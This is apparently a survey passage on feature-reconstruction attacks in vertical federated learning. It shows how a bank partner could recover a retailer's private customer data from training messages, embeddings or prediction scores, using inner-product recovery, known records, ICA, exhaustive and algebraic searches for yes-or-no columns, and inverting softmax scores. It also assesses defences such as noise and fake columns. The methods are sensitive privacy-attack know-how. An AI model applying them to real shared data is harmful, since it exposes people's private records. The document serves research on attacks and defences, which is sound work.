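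Wide embeddings reverse much of the blurring. In a neural network, each gradient is a list of q numbers, so one batch gives q equations in the same s inner products. With q = 100 and s = 32, the bank could solve for all 32 inner products, provided the gradients are independent and it has the customer's embeddings from immediately before and after the update.

If every round covers all n customers, a short run of logistic regression is enough. Let K be the n × n table of inner products between customers, and let g be the list of gradients in one round. The messages then change by −(η/n) K g. The bank multiplies each change by −n/η, which leaves K g. It puts the results from d rounds side by side in a table D and the matching gradients in a table G. If the columns of D are independent, then

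K = D (GᵀD)⁻¹ Dᵀ.

For ten features, this takes ten updates and therefore eleven messages per customer. By Yang, Ren and colleagues' count, eleven rounds also gave the bank enough equations to solve for the data. But the bank actually gets K, which determines everything except the rotation. Gradients from neighbouring rounds are often almost proportional, so a real bank would probably need more rounds to limit rounding errors.

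The bank can use K to build a table with n rows and d columns that has the right inner products. Any such table is the retailer's own table after some rotation or reflection. Specifying a rotation takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, which is 45 for 10 features. If the retailer has 1,000 customers, the bank would need to find 45 unknown numbers to recover 10,000 private values.

Lengths and inner products determine much less of the retailer's table when features greatly outnumber customers. A thousand customers have only 500,500 of these values, however many features the retailer records, so a table with a million columns would remain largely undetermined. But a bank and a retailer would normally share far more customers than the retailer has features.

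The bank can compare customers without knowing the learning rate η. If η is constant, every inner product is off by the same factor, so the bank still gets the correct angles and can tell which customers are closest to each other. If the retailer secretly changes η between rounds, the bank can still compare customers within a round, because the same factor applies to all of them.

All of this assumes plain gradient descent. The rotation argument fails for Adam and RMSprop, as Semenov and colleagues also point out. They show that, under a standard condition on the loss function, Adam still converges to the same final loss on rotated data. That result concerns accuracy, and it does not stop a bank that recorded the messages from ruling out rotated datasets that would have remained possible under plain gradient descent.

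Other researchers treat inner products as sensitive in themselves. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2026) considers a table of inner products between columns, whereas this section has looked at inner products between customers. When the data consist of 0s and 1s, an attacker can try to reconstruct them from this table by solving an integer program. In simulations, even moderate noise in the table brought the chance of a complete reconstruction close to zero, and the share of entries recovered correctly fell steadily as the noise grew.

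### After training ends

Once the weights stop changing, the bank loses its source of inner products. The ambiguity behind the redundant equations then returns, because records Ax and weights WA⁻¹ give the same embeddings as x and W for any invertible matrix A. A can stretch and skew the data as well as rotate them, so the embeddings no longer determine lengths or distances. A bank that sees only these embeddings therefore knows less than one that kept the messages from training.

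Training narrows the choice of A because each record affects both the message and the weight update. The imaginary retailer's weights change by −η g (Ax)ᵀ = −η g xᵀAᵀ, but they would have to change by −η g xᵀA⁻¹ to keep producing the right messages. If the records vary in all d directions, the two changes are equal for every record only when Aᵀ = A⁻¹, meaning A is orthogonal.

Even with fixed weights, the embeddings preserve some structure in the raw data. Two customers with the same record always have the same embedding. A customer whose record lies halfway between two others has an embedding halfway between theirs.

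### A retailer with one feature

With a single feature, the rotation argument leaves only the sign open, so the training messages should determine the data up to sign. Hu and colleagues prove that they do, for a bank in a weaker position than the one described so far. Encryption hides the retailer's embeddings from this bank, which receives only the gradient for its own weights. It proceeds as follows:

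1. The bank's gradient is a weighted sum of its own customer records, with one unknown coefficient per customer in the batch. If the batch has no more customers than the bank has features, the bank can solve for the coefficients. It subtracts the part that comes from its own features and labels, which leaves the retailer's z for each customer.
2. All customers in a batch share the same weight θ, so dividing one z by another gives the ratio of their feature values.
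3. Each new pass through the data shuffles customers into new batches. This connects the ratios from different batches until the bank knows every customer's value relative to that of one reference customer.
4. The bank compares the reference customer's z in two different rounds. By the update rule, the difference is a known number times the square of that customer's value. Taking the square root gives the value up to sign.

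With m batches per pass and s customers per batch, the attack needs at most ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 passes or two, whichever is larger. It succeeds with probability at least 1 − O(1/m^(s−1)). For 1,024 customers in batches of 16, there are 64 batches, so seven passes are enough, but the bank must hold at least 16 features of its own. In the unencrypted protocol, the bank already has every z, so it can skip the first step, and the upper limit on the batch size no longer applies.

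The sign is the same for the whole column, so if the feature is monthly spending, which cannot be negative, the bank knows every value exactly. The proof assumes that the data come from a continuous distribution, so it does not directly cover a column of 0s and 1s.

*Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* shows that a single private feature can also be exposed after training. An active party that knows only the signs of the model's parameters can reconstruct the feature perfectly, given enough predictions. Even with fixed weights, the predictions alone don't determine the feature's scale, but a known range can. If the feature runs from 0 to 1, then among many customers the largest and smallest contributions come from people near the two ends, and the active party can use the sign of the weight to work out which end is which.

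### Records the bank already knows

With two or more features, the bank needs some outside knowledge to undo the rotation. The most direct kind is a few real records. If the embedding width q is at least d, W loses no information, and the bank knows d linearly independent records, it can solve for W and invert every other embedding.

For example, suppose the retailer has two features per customer and uses its finished model to send the bank a two-number embedding for each one. The bank knows that customers with records (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the embeddings (1, 3) and (3, 4). A third customer's embedding is (11, 13), which equals −1 times the first embedding plus 4 times the second. The same combination of the known records, −(1, 0) + 4(1, 1), gives the third customer's record, (3, 4). The bank can do this without knowing how the retailer trained the model.

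Logistic regression sends only one number per customer in each round, but this does not prevent the attack during training. If each round covers all customers and the weights in d rounds are independent of one another, the messages from those rounds together serve as an embedding of width d.

Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, describe a plausible source of known records, a small group of people who pool their own data. Some of the bank's staff presumably shop at the retailer, and ten colleagues might be enough for ten features. But they would have to know their records in the form the retailer stores them, including how it scales spending and codes categories.

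A bank that already has a rotated copy of the data can narrow down the original even if it knows fewer than d records. Each independent known record fixes one direction, so if the data has 16 features and the bank knows four such records, only rotations of the remaining 12 dimensions are possible. With d − 1 known records, the only alternative to the true data is a single reflection of it.

Liu, Giannella and Kargupta used this in their 2006 attack on published, rotated data. The attacker picks a rotation at random from those that fit the known records and uses it to estimate the others. The attacker can also calculate which estimate is most likely to be accurate, and so choose the most exposed person. The chance of success depends on how far the target's record lies from the nearest combination of known records, which the attacker can measure from the rotated data. If two dimensions remain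 free, the chance that the relative error is at most ε is

(2/π) · arcsin(ε‖x‖ / 2δ),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the record and δ is this distance. When δ is very small, the estimate is certain to be within the tolerance. For a record whose distance is 5% of its length, the chance of an error below 7% is about one half. The 2006 paper gives this formula for any number of free dimensions, but it is exact only for two. Giannella and colleagues later corrected it.

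They also removed the assumption that the attacker knows which published record belongs to which known person. Their method matches known records to published ones by length and distance. A known record of length 5 can only correspond to a rotated record of length 5, and the distances between known records must match those between the corresponding rotated records. In vertical learning the bank does not need this step, because each embedding arrives with a customer ID.

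On a real dataset with 16 dimensions, an attacker who knew four records could estimate an unknown record with an error below 7%, with probability above 0.8. Exact recovery would take 16 known records. The error is relative to the length of the whole record as a vector, so columns with large values dominate it. If one column holds income in euros and another holds the number of children, an estimate could have an error below 7% and still get the number of children completely wrong.

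Semenov and colleagues propose a way to protect a retailer when the bank knows the retailer's starting weights. The retailer multiplies its data by a secret orthogonal matrix before training, so the bank again gets only a rotated copy. This does not stop attacks that use known records, because every attack in the last few paragraphs starts from a rotated copy.

### Knowing how the data are distributed

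Liu, Giannella and Kargupta show that a bank with no records of the retailer's customers can also undo the rotation using a sample of similar people. Data usually vary more in some directions than in others, and rotating the data rotates these directions with them. The bank finds the directions of greatest variation in the sample and in the rotated data, then matches them in order. This determines the rotation except that each direction could point either way, which leaves 2^d possibilities. The bank tries them all and keeps the one that makes the sample look most like the rotated data.

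The attack was tested on three columns of a census table: age, years of education and working hours per week. With a 5% sample, the recovered values closely followed the originals, and larger samples gave smaller errors. The running time grew quickly with the number of features. On 5,250 synthetic records, the attack took 143 seconds for two features and about 35 hours for twelve.

However, high dimension may not be much of an obstacle. If the data are not centred on zero, the attacker can choose each direction's sign separately by comparing averages, which takes d comparisons instead of a search through all 2^d sign combinations. Data that vary equally in every direction are a more basic obstacle, and the attack fails on them. For example, a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on zero looks the same after any rotation. Directions with almost equal variation are also easy to mix up in a small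 sample.

Independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method for separating mixed signals, works without a sample. It treats each number in the embedding as a mixture of the features. Mixtures of independent quantities tend to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so ICA searches for combinations of the embedding's numbers that look as little like a bell curve as possible. According to *A Survey of Attack Techniques on Privacy-Preserving Data Perturbation Methods* by Liu, Giannella and Kargupta, ICA recovers the features up to their order and scale, provided that the features are independent, at most one is normally distributed, q is at least d, and W has full rank.

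This does not contradict the theorem. Infinitely many datasets still fit the messages, but only the real one has independent features, apart from copies that reorder or rescale them. In the rest, some features are mixtures of the real ones and therefore depend on one another. ICA also works when the ambiguity is any invertible matrix, so the bank can use it on a finished model. A bank that knows the names and ranges of the retailer's columns, as Luo and colleagues assume, could often work out the order and scale too. For example, a recovered column whose values are distributed like ages is probably the age column.

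Liu, Giannella and Kargupta think that the unknown order and scale make accurate recovery harder, and that the conditions are unlikely to hold in many practical situations. In shopping data, for example, customers who visit more often usually spend more, so these two features are not independent.

The survey also describes an attack by Guo and Wu that avoids some of these problems. Their attacker knows some original records but not which rotated records they correspond to. The attacker runs ICA separately on the known records and on the transformed data. Even if neither result gives the true features, the two are related in a way that lets the attacker estimate the remaining records. The attack applies to any square, invertible transformation, not only rotations.

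Giannella and colleagues expect the method to be quite inaccurate when the attacker knows very few records, and note that it doesn't indicate which estimates are reliable. *Mitigating the ICA Attack against Rotation Based Transformation for Privacy Preserving Clustering* (2009) likewise attributes the attack's power to known records that represent the whole population well. Ten bank employees would hardly represent all of a retailer's customers, so the known-record attack is the better choice for a bank in that position.

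### Tests on vertical learning

No published study appears to have used ICA, or the attacks on rotated data, against embeddings from vertical federated learning. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) groups feature attacks by whether they use predictions or embeddings. The embedding attacks it describes include solving equations directly and recovering binary features.

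*Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning* comes closest to the known-record attack. It gives the minimum amount of data an attacker must already hold to reconstruct all of the victim's inputs in vertical regression.

*Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) tested an equation-solving attack on encrypted vertical logistic regression. The attacker has the coordinator's decryption key and the victim's weight gradients. It uses the gradients to work out how θ changes between rounds, so each change in z gives a linear equation in x with known coefficients. If the coefficient matrix has full rank, the attacker recovers all the private data. Otherwise, the rank measures how much leaks. Yang, Ren and colleagues mask the same gradients in their protocol to prevent this.

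A test of ICA would have to account for how companies encode their data. ICA's main assumption is that the inputs are independent, but the 0s and 1s that represent a single category always add up to 1, so a table with many categories would violate it.

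## Can yes-or-no features be recovered, and does high dimension prevent it?

In the attacks described so far, a bank needed known records, a sample of similar people or independent features to recover data from a retailer with two or more features. Ye and colleagues showed in a 2022 preprint that the bank needs none of these if some of the retailer's columns contain only 0s and 1s. Such columns are common in sensitive data, for example gender, a test result or whether someone has a loyalty card. A 2025 journal version tests six datasets instead of five and strengthens the proposed defence. It also swaps the party labels, so party A is the passive party in the preprint and the active party in the journal version.

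### Why a rotation does not hide a column of 0s and 1s

Suppose the retailer holds two features for four customers. The loyalty-card column is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the column of purchases last month is (2, 5, 1, 3). The retailer's bottom model sends two numbers per customer, the sum of the two features and their difference (card minus purchases). The bank receives the sums (3, 5, 2, 3) and the differences (−1, −5, 0, −3), but does not know how the retailer calculated them.

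Both columns are mixtures of the private ones, so the right mixture of them gives a private column back. The bank doesn't know the proportions, but it can look for a mixture that contains only 0s and 1s. The values for two customers are enough to fix the proportions, so the bank tries each possible pattern of 0s and 1s for customers 1 and 2, except (0, 0), which gives a column of zeros.

| Pattern for customers 1 and 2 | Share of sums | Share of differences | Values for all four customers |
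|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −0.1 | −0.3 | (0, 1, −0.2, 0.6) |
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | (1, 1, 0.8, 0.6) |

Only the first pattern gives 0s and 1s for everyone, so the bank now has the loyalty-card column.

The infinite-solutions theorem still holds here, but rotating the retailer's records only replaces its two columns with mixtures of them. This does not change the column space, which is the set of all mixtures of the two columns. Every dataset that fits has the same column space, and the only nonzero column of 0s and 1s in it is (1, 0, 1, 0).

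The column space also stays the same when the ambiguity can be any invertible matrix, as it can once training has ended. The bank therefore needs only embeddings from the finished model, whether the retailer trained with plain gradient descent or Adam.

The purchases column stays hidden, because many mixtures of the two private columns could be a list of purchases. A bank that also kept the training messages may have K, the table of inner products between customers, which would let it go further than Ye and colleagues do. K is a sum with one part for each private column, so subtracting the loyalty card's part leaves the inner products of the remaining columns. In the example only the purchases column remains, so the bank recovers it up to sign, and the sign is known because purchases cannot be negative. With more columns, each one the bank recovers reduces by one the number of dimensions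 in which a rotation is still possible.

A recovered column has no name. The bank knows that customers 1 and 3 have some feature that customers 2 and 4 lack, but it has to work out which one. If it knows the names of the retailer's columns, the proportion of 1s may be enough to identify the right one. Where it isn't, the bank can check the column against the values it already knows for a few customers.

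The retailer cannot prevent the attack by adding a constant to its embeddings or by coding yes and no as 7 and 3. Ye and colleagues point out that the bank can subtract one customer's embedding from all the others, which removes the constant. It then recovers the same two groups of customers, though it may not know which group is "yes".

### The search

For n customers and d features, the bank puts the embeddings in a table Z with n rows and q columns, and proceeds as follows:

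1. It picks d columns of Z that are linearly independent.
2. It picks d customers whose rows in those columns are also independent.
3. For each pattern of 0s and 1s on those d customers, except all zeros, it solves for the proportions that produce the pattern.
4. It applies the proportions to all n customers and keeps the result if every value is 0 or 1.

This search takes 2^d − 1 attempts, compared with 2ⁿ for trying every possible column. The total work is about n·d·2^d operations, or roughly 300 million for 30,000 customers and ten features, which a laptop can do in seconds. The search cannot miss a yes-or-no column, because it tries every pattern the column could have on the d chosen customers, and that pattern fixes the proportions.

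In statistics, Slawski, Hein and Lutsik (2014) had already used a very similar search in *Matrix factorization with Binary Components*. They separated mixtures of cell types in blood samples, where a 1 means that a site on the DNA carries a chemical mark called methylation. Such a search can return a column that was never in the data if another 0/1 column exists among the mixtures of the real columns whose proportions add up to one. For columns filled by coin tosses, they proved that the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of rows, n. The main term of their bound is 4·C(d, 3)·(3/4)ⁿ, where C(d, 3) is the number of ways to choose three of the d columns. For ten columns and 100 rows, one per customer, it is about 1.5 in ten billion.

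Unlike coin tosses, real columns can depend on each other. If every premium member also has a loyalty card, subtracting the premium column from the loyalty column gives another column of 0s and 1s, marking cardholders who aren't premium members. The bank might mistake this column for one of the retailer's features. Ye and colleagues consider this a privacy leak too.

The exact search fails if the retailer adds noise, because no mixture then gives exact 0s and 1s. Ye and colleagues' second version therefore looks for the closest fit. It samples r customers, favouring those with the most influence on the fit, and tries every pattern of 0s and 1s on them. For each pattern, it finds the best proportions by least squares, rounds everyone else's value to 0 or 1, and measures the remaining error. It then chooses the pattern with the smallest error.

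They prove that, with constant probability, this comes within a factor 1 + ε of the best possible error if r is on the order of d·log d/ε². That guarantee is of little practical use. For ten features and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 92 customers even if its unstated constant is only 1, and 2⁹² patterns are too many to try. The evidence that the noisy version works therefore comes from experiments, in which they set r = d + 1, ran the search 20 times and kept the result with the smallest error.

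### What the experiments found

Ye and colleagues split public datasets between two parties and trained a neural network on each, cut at the first layer. After training, they passed the whole dataset through the model and attacked the embeddings. Without noise, they recovered every yes-or-no column exactly in all six datasets of the journal version, where the passive party held between 6 and 12 features. The preprint also includes a mushroom dataset with 15 features, five of them yes-or-no, and the attack recovered all five.

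In the Covertype data, which describe areas of forest, four of the passive party's ten columns came from one category, so each area has a 1 in at most one of them. Any sum of these columns is also a column of 0s and 1s, and the attack returned all 15 possible combinations, including the four originals. The originals are easy to pick out because the other 11 are sums of them.

The next table shows attack accuracy and model accuracy, in percent, when the passive party added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value it sent. Attack accuracy is the share of records for which the attack's output matches a real column, and model accuracy is measured on test data.

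| Dataset | Records | Features (yes-or-no) | Attack, σ = 0.3 | Attack, σ = 0.9 | Model, no noise | Model, σ = 0.3 | Model, σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 41,188 | 8 (1) | 65.3 | 68.0 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 10 (1) | 53.4 | 47.6 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 80.8 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 6 (1) | 58.8 | 54.7 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 94.7 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 10 (4) | 92.0 | 67.4 | 95.3 | 88.8 | 77.8 |
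| COVID | 5,434 | 12 (12) | 84.6 | 71.5 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Monkey-pox | 25,000 | 8 (8) | 74.3 | 57.2 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.3 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that noise does not protect the data satisfactorily, and cite the Bank data, where attack accuracy never fell below 60%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 65% of clients have the same value in a column, an attacker who guesses that value for everyone is 65% accurate without any embeddings. Their score also compares the output with every real column and counts the best match, which favours the attacker when there are many columns. They give no baseline for guessing without embeddings, so the scores between 50% and 70% are hard to interpret.

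The Covertype result is more convincing. At σ = 0.3 the attack was still 92% accurate, while the model had lost 6.5 points of accuracy. Even at σ = 0.9, where the attack averaged 67% accuracy, its best run was above 95%. On the Credit data, σ = 0.3 reduced the attack to nearly random guessing and lowered the model's accuracy by only half a point. A retailer would have to find out whether its data behaved more like Covertype or Credit before choosing σ.

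### Is the search hard when there are many features?

Ye and colleagues prove that deciding whether a table's column space contains a nonzero column of 0s and 1s is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no fast method works for every table. They also claim that the attack is feasible "unless the feature dimension is exceedingly large". A retailer might conclude that its data is safe if its table has enough columns.

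The proof starts from a puzzle called Exact Cover. Given some items and a list of sets, the question is whether one can choose sets that together contain each item exactly once. For items 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}, the answer is yes: choose {1, 2} and {3}. Ye and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a table with one column for each set and one extra column. Its rows are of three kinds:

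- For each column there is a row with a 1 in that column and 0s elsewhere. A mixture's values in these rows are its own proportions, so each proportion must be 0 or 1. Each set is either chosen or not.
- For each item there is a row with a 1 for every set that contains it and −1 in the extra column.
- One last row has twice the size of each set, and minus twice the number of items in the extra column. Its value is always even, so it can only be 0.

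The last row forces the mixture to include the extra column, because without that column it could not include any sets and would be all zeros. The last row also forces the sizes of the chosen sets to add up to the number of items. The item rows require each item to be in at least one chosen set. Each item is therefore in exactly one chosen set, so the table has a suitable mixture exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

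This shows that some tables are hard to search, but not that a retailer's table is one of them. Real customer records don't look like the rows above. Cryptographers want problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, and NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that.

For moderate d, the search's running times are more direct evidence. Ye and colleagues ran it in C++ on a mid-range Amazon cloud server, using random data for 5,000 and 10,000 records. They timed it with 10 to 28 features and extrapolated to 29 and 30. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of records and roughly doubled with each extra feature. The noise-tolerant version took about twice as long. They note that the bank can work offline for weeks or months, and could use graphics processors.

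Search time roughly doubles with each added feature, so it eventually becomes too long for any computer. If 28 features took an hour, 40 would take about eight months and 60 about a million years. The features to count are the network inputs, and ten categories with six options each already make 60. The columns of each category add up to 1 for every customer, so nine of the 60 are redundant and the search covers 51 dimensions, which is still far too many.

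If several passive parties use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of their embeddings, an attacker has to search all their features together. If three retailers had 12 features each, the attacker could not search each retailer's 12 separately and would have to search all 36 at once.

### Faster methods

Slawski and colleagues discard a candidate as soon as one customer's value is neither 0 nor 1, so the bank does not have to check every candidate against all n customers. The Littlewood–Offord lemma from combinatorics limits how many candidates can survive such a check. With 20 dimensions, one further customer typically rules out at least 65% of them. Slawski and colleagues argue that about d checks should then be enough, which for 10,000 customers and 28 features would mean about 350 times fewer checks. They also use integer programming, which can rule out large groups of candidates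 at once, and report handling 80 dimensions, where a full search would cover about 10²⁴ patterns.

Cryptographers have gone further with a related question, the hidden subset sum problem. Someone holds a list of secret numbers, adds up many random selections from it, and publishes only the remainder of each sum after division by a known large number. The attacker must find both the secret numbers and the selections from these remainders. The problem arose from a method for speeding up digital signatures. In 1999 Nguyen and Stern published the first attack on the problem that was better than exhaustive search.

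Logistic regression on yes-or-no features has the same form. For each customer, the retailer sends θ·x, the sum of the weights of the features that customer has. The weights are the secret numbers, and the customers' records are the selections.

Coron and Gini's *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Solving the Hidden Subset Sum Problem* divides the attack into two steps. The first uses the published sums to find the space spanned by the hidden columns of 0s and 1s, and the second finds the columns themselves. The first step does not work in ordinary vertical learning because it needs very long exact integers. For 70 hidden columns, each published sum has about 772 bits, whereas a 32-bit embedding value has 24 significant bits. But a bank with wide embeddings already has the column space and can go straight to the second step.

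That step replaces the search with algebra. A number y is 0 or 1 exactly when y² = y. In the loyalty-card example, let the bank mix a times the sums with b times the differences. Customer 3 has the embedding (2, 0), so the mixture gives 2a, and the condition is 4a² = 2a. Customer 1 gives (3a − b)² = 3a − b, which expands to

9a² − 6ab + b² = 3a − b.

Coron and Gini treat a², ab and b² as separate unknowns, which makes every equation linear. The four customers give four equations in five unknowns, which reduce to a = b and a² = ab = b² = a/2. Requiring a² to be the square of a again leaves a = b = 0.5 as the only nonzero solution, which recovers the loyalty card feature without trying any patterns.

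With d yes-or-no columns, the linear equations have d independent solutions, which Coron and Gini separate by computing eigenvectors. The number of unknowns grows with d² rather than 2^d, but the bank needs about d²/2 customers. For 100 columns they would use 5,200 customers, and for 250 columns they used 31,750. The whole attack on 250 columns took 245 minutes on a desktop processor, including 45 for the second step, whereas a search would have had to cover 2²⁵⁰ patterns.

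Nguyen and Stern's older method needs far fewer published sums than Coron and Gini's but much more time. For 170 hidden columns, it took 447 minutes with 340 sums, while Coron and Gini's took 20 minutes with 14,790. A retailer and a bank with tens of thousands of shared customers would have enough for the faster method to work. *Provably Solving the Hidden Subset Sum Problem via Statistical Learning* (Coron and Gini, 2021) later replaced the algebra with a statistical method that provably takes polynomial time, and reached 250 columns in practice using independent component analysis.

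Three things separate these results from an attack on a real retailer:

- Coron and Gini assume that every hidden column consists of 0s and 1s. The example above suggests that a numeric column does no harm, because it satisfies no equation like y² = y and so adds no solution of its own. But their published algorithm expects d solutions, and a bank would have to adapt it.
- They calculate with exact integers, and use remainders modulo 3 to save time. Embeddings are rounded decimals, and rounding errors could spoil a system with tens of thousands of equations.
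- They assume that the hidden columns are random, so that the products of pairs of columns are independent. The columns that encode one category break this assumption, because the product of any two of them is 0 for every customer. A category with four options adds six unwanted solutions to the four real ones.

The last difference matters most, because retailers usually reach a high feature dimension by encoding categories. The faster search of Slawski and colleagues also has trouble with encoded categories. The columns for one category never overlap, so every sum of them is a valid column of 0s and 1s, and checking more customers does not eliminate these candidates. A category with 50 options has about 10¹⁵ such sums. A bank that knows how the retailer encodes categories could probably exploit that structure, but none of these papers tries it. With enough customers, high dimension therefore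 gives very little protection to a table of unrelated yes-or-no answers. Whether it protects a table full of encoded categories is an open question.

Researchers have recently applied the hidden subset sum problem to federated learning, but not to the vertical kind. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, study decentralised learning, in which each participant averages its neighbours' models under secure aggregation. Colluding participants pool the averages they receive and use lattice methods to work out the individual models, from which they can try to reconstruct training data. The hidden small integers in this attack are the averaging weights, and the private information is in the numbers they multiply, whereas in vertical learning the private records are themselves the hidden 0s and 1s. The attack also assumes that a known factor turns the averaging weights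 into small integers, and it needs at least as many independent averages as there are hidden models. The result suggests that these lattice methods work on machine-learning data, but it does not show that anyone can recover a retailer's features.

### Misleading the search with fake features

Ye and colleagues propose that the retailer hide its real columns behind invented ones. In the basic version, the retailer sends

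z = PQx + a·u,

where Q compresses the d features of x into d − 1 numbers, P expands these to the embedding width, u is a learned list of q numbers, and a is a random bit drawn for each customer. Compressing the record generally pushes the real yes-or-no columns slightly out of the column space. The random bits form a column that is exactly in it. The bank's search therefore returns the invented column, which matches any real one about half the time. In the tests, attack accuracy fell to between 50% and 51.3% on all six datasets.

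The preprint acknowledges that a bank can get round this by finding the invented column and keeping only the customers whose random bit is 0. The term a·u disappears for these customers, and the bank can attack what remains. Ye and colleagues tested this in the journal version. With one fake column, the bank recovered the real column with 93.8% accuracy on the Bank data and 97.7% on the Credit data. With two fake columns, the figures were 90.2% and 97.7%. Compression had evidently shifted the real column only slightly.

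They propose adding more fake columns. With m fake columns, the customers' random bits divide them into 2^m groups, and the bank can attack customers together only if they are in the same group. If 2^m is at least n, the average group has no more than one customer. This takes 16 fake columns for the Bank data and 20 for Covertype.

With the smallest number of fake columns that meets the condition, the model's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on the Monkey-pox data, 1.7 on COVID and 1.3 on Credit, but rose by 0.3 on Covertype. With ten more fake columns than necessary, the drop on Credit was 4.4 points. Training took 8 to 12% longer. The preprint, which tested a single fake column, described the defence as free of accuracy loss, and the journal version calls the loss negligible.

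The grouping argument covers only a bank that sorts customers by their random bits. Those bits are unrelated to the real features, so a bank that had found all the fake columns could use regression over all customers at once to estimate how much each fake column adds to the embedding, then subtract it. It would first have to search d − 1 + m dimensions, which is 23 for the Bank data and 29 for Covertype. Both are within the range that Ye and colleagues consider practical. They tested their adaptive attack with only one and two fake columns, so it is not clear that the full defence would hold.

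### Conditions the attack needs

The bank needs more than d embeddings that the retailer computed with the same weights. It can get them from one large training batch or from prediction requests.

The embedding width q must also be at least d. Ye and colleagues consider this normal because designers usually make the first hidden layer wider than the input. In their experiments, that layer had 60 to 300 units for at most 15 features. But a retailer with 100 inputs could choose an embedding of 50 numbers. The bank would then see only 50 mixtures of the 100 columns, and generally couldn't combine them to recover a real column. Logistic regression has q = 1, so the bank would have to combine the messages from at least d rounds, as in the known-record attack.

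The weight matrix W must have full rank, or it loses information about the record. Ye and colleagues expect W to have full rank because training starts from random weights, and they cite experiments in which the weight matrices of well-trained networks kept full rank.

Finally, the attack requires the cut to be at the first layer. Deeper bottom models apply a nonlinear function between layers, so the embeddings are no longer the linear mixtures of private columns that the search relies on. Ye and colleagues expect recovery to be much harder with deeper models. They point out that a network with two or more layers can approximate any function, so for any record there are weights that would produce a given embedding. Like the infinite-solutions theorem, this does not show that such weights are likely in a network trained in the usual way on real customers.

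## What if the attacker knows the model but has fewer equations than unknown features?

Most of the attacks described so far start from embeddings. Cryptography can hide the embeddings, but the bank still needs the final scores, such as a 69% chance that an applicant will repay. Luo and colleagues asked what a bank can work out from the scores if it also knows every weight in the trained model.

A bank that knows the weights can rule out the rotated datasets of the infinite-solutions theorem, because those datasets fit only if the weights rotate too. The retailer's remaining protection is that the bank needs d independent equations to solve for a customer's d unknown features.

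### Turning scores back into equations

With two classes, repaid and not repaid, the bank gets one equation. In the example from the first section, the score is 0.69. The bank undoes the sigmoid by computing ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8 and subtracts its own share of 0.2, which leaves θ·x = 0.6. If the retailer has only one feature, dividing 0.6 by that feature's weight gives its exact value.

With k classes, the model uses separate weights to compute a total for each class. The softmax function turns these totals into scores that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every total leaves the scores unchanged, so the bank cannot recover the totals. It can recover the differences between them, because ln(p₁/p₂) equals the first total minus the second. That gives k − 1 equations, which the bank can solve exactly if d is at most k − 1 and at least d of the equations are independent.

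Luo and colleagues give an example with three classes. A bank knows that a customer is 25 and has an income of 2,000. A fintech company knows the customer's deposit, 8,000, and how often they shop online, 3. The weights are:

| Class | Age | Income | Deposit | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

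The scores are 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. The logarithms of their ratios are 2.334 and 0.539. After subtracting the effect of age and income, the bank has

0.0003 · deposit + 0.01 · shopping = 2.434
−0.0002 · deposit + 0.03 · shopping = −1.511.

The solution is a deposit of 8,011.8 and a shopping figure of 3.046. The small errors come from rounding the scores to three decimals.

In tests, the attack's error was zero whenever the number of unknown features, d, was at most k − 1, where k is the number of classes. On a dataset of electric motor signals with 11 classes, it recovered ten unknown features exactly. A two-class loan model exposes only one feature this way.

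Scores for more customers do not help the bank, because each new customer adds k − 1 equations and d unknowns. Retraining could help, because if the companies update the model and score the same customer again, the bank gets k − 1 new equations for the same d unknowns. With two classes and ten unchanging features, ten sufficiently different versions of the model would be enough.

Decision trees leak in a different way, because the bank can discard every path that contradicts its own data or the predicted class. In Luo and colleagues' example, only two of the five paths fit the customer's age and income, and only one of those fits the predicted class. That path requires a deposit above 5,000, so the bank learns that the customer's deposit exceeds that amount.

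### When there are too few equations

Suppose the retailer has two features, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, with weights (1, 0.5). A customer's record is (0.8, 0.9), so the retailer's share of the total is 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25. The bank can recover 1.25 from a two-class score, but infinitely many pairs of feature values would produce it.

Luo and colleagues choose the minimum-norm solution, the one closest to zero. Here it is (1, 0.5), and the mean squared error per feature is (0.2² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.10. They found that this choice often gave much better estimates than random guessing, although the error grew with the number of unknown features.

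The minimum-norm solution is the part of the true record that lies along the weights, so its squared error is the squared length of the record minus the squared length of the estimate. The attack therefore does well when most values are close to zero. For their credit card data, Luo and colleagues' figures imply an average squared value of about 0.07. An attacker who guessed zero for every feature would have a mean squared error of 0.07 without seeing any scores. Guessing uniformly at random between 0 and 1 gives an expected error of at least 0.083 on any data, so beating random guesses here is weak evidence that the scores leaked anything.

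*Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* proposes a harder baseline, which is to guess 0.5 every time. This beats uniform random guessing by exactly 1/12, or 0.083, on any data. In its experiments, guessing 0.5 also beat the minimum-norm attack for the most part on three of four datasets. The paper then improves on this baseline by using the scores together with the known range of each feature. In the example, the methods compare as follows:

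| Method | Guess | Error per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 |
| Solution closest to zero | (1, 0.5) | 0.100 |
| Solution closest to 0.5 | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.025 |
| Centre of the possible solutions | (0.875, 0.75) | 0.014 |

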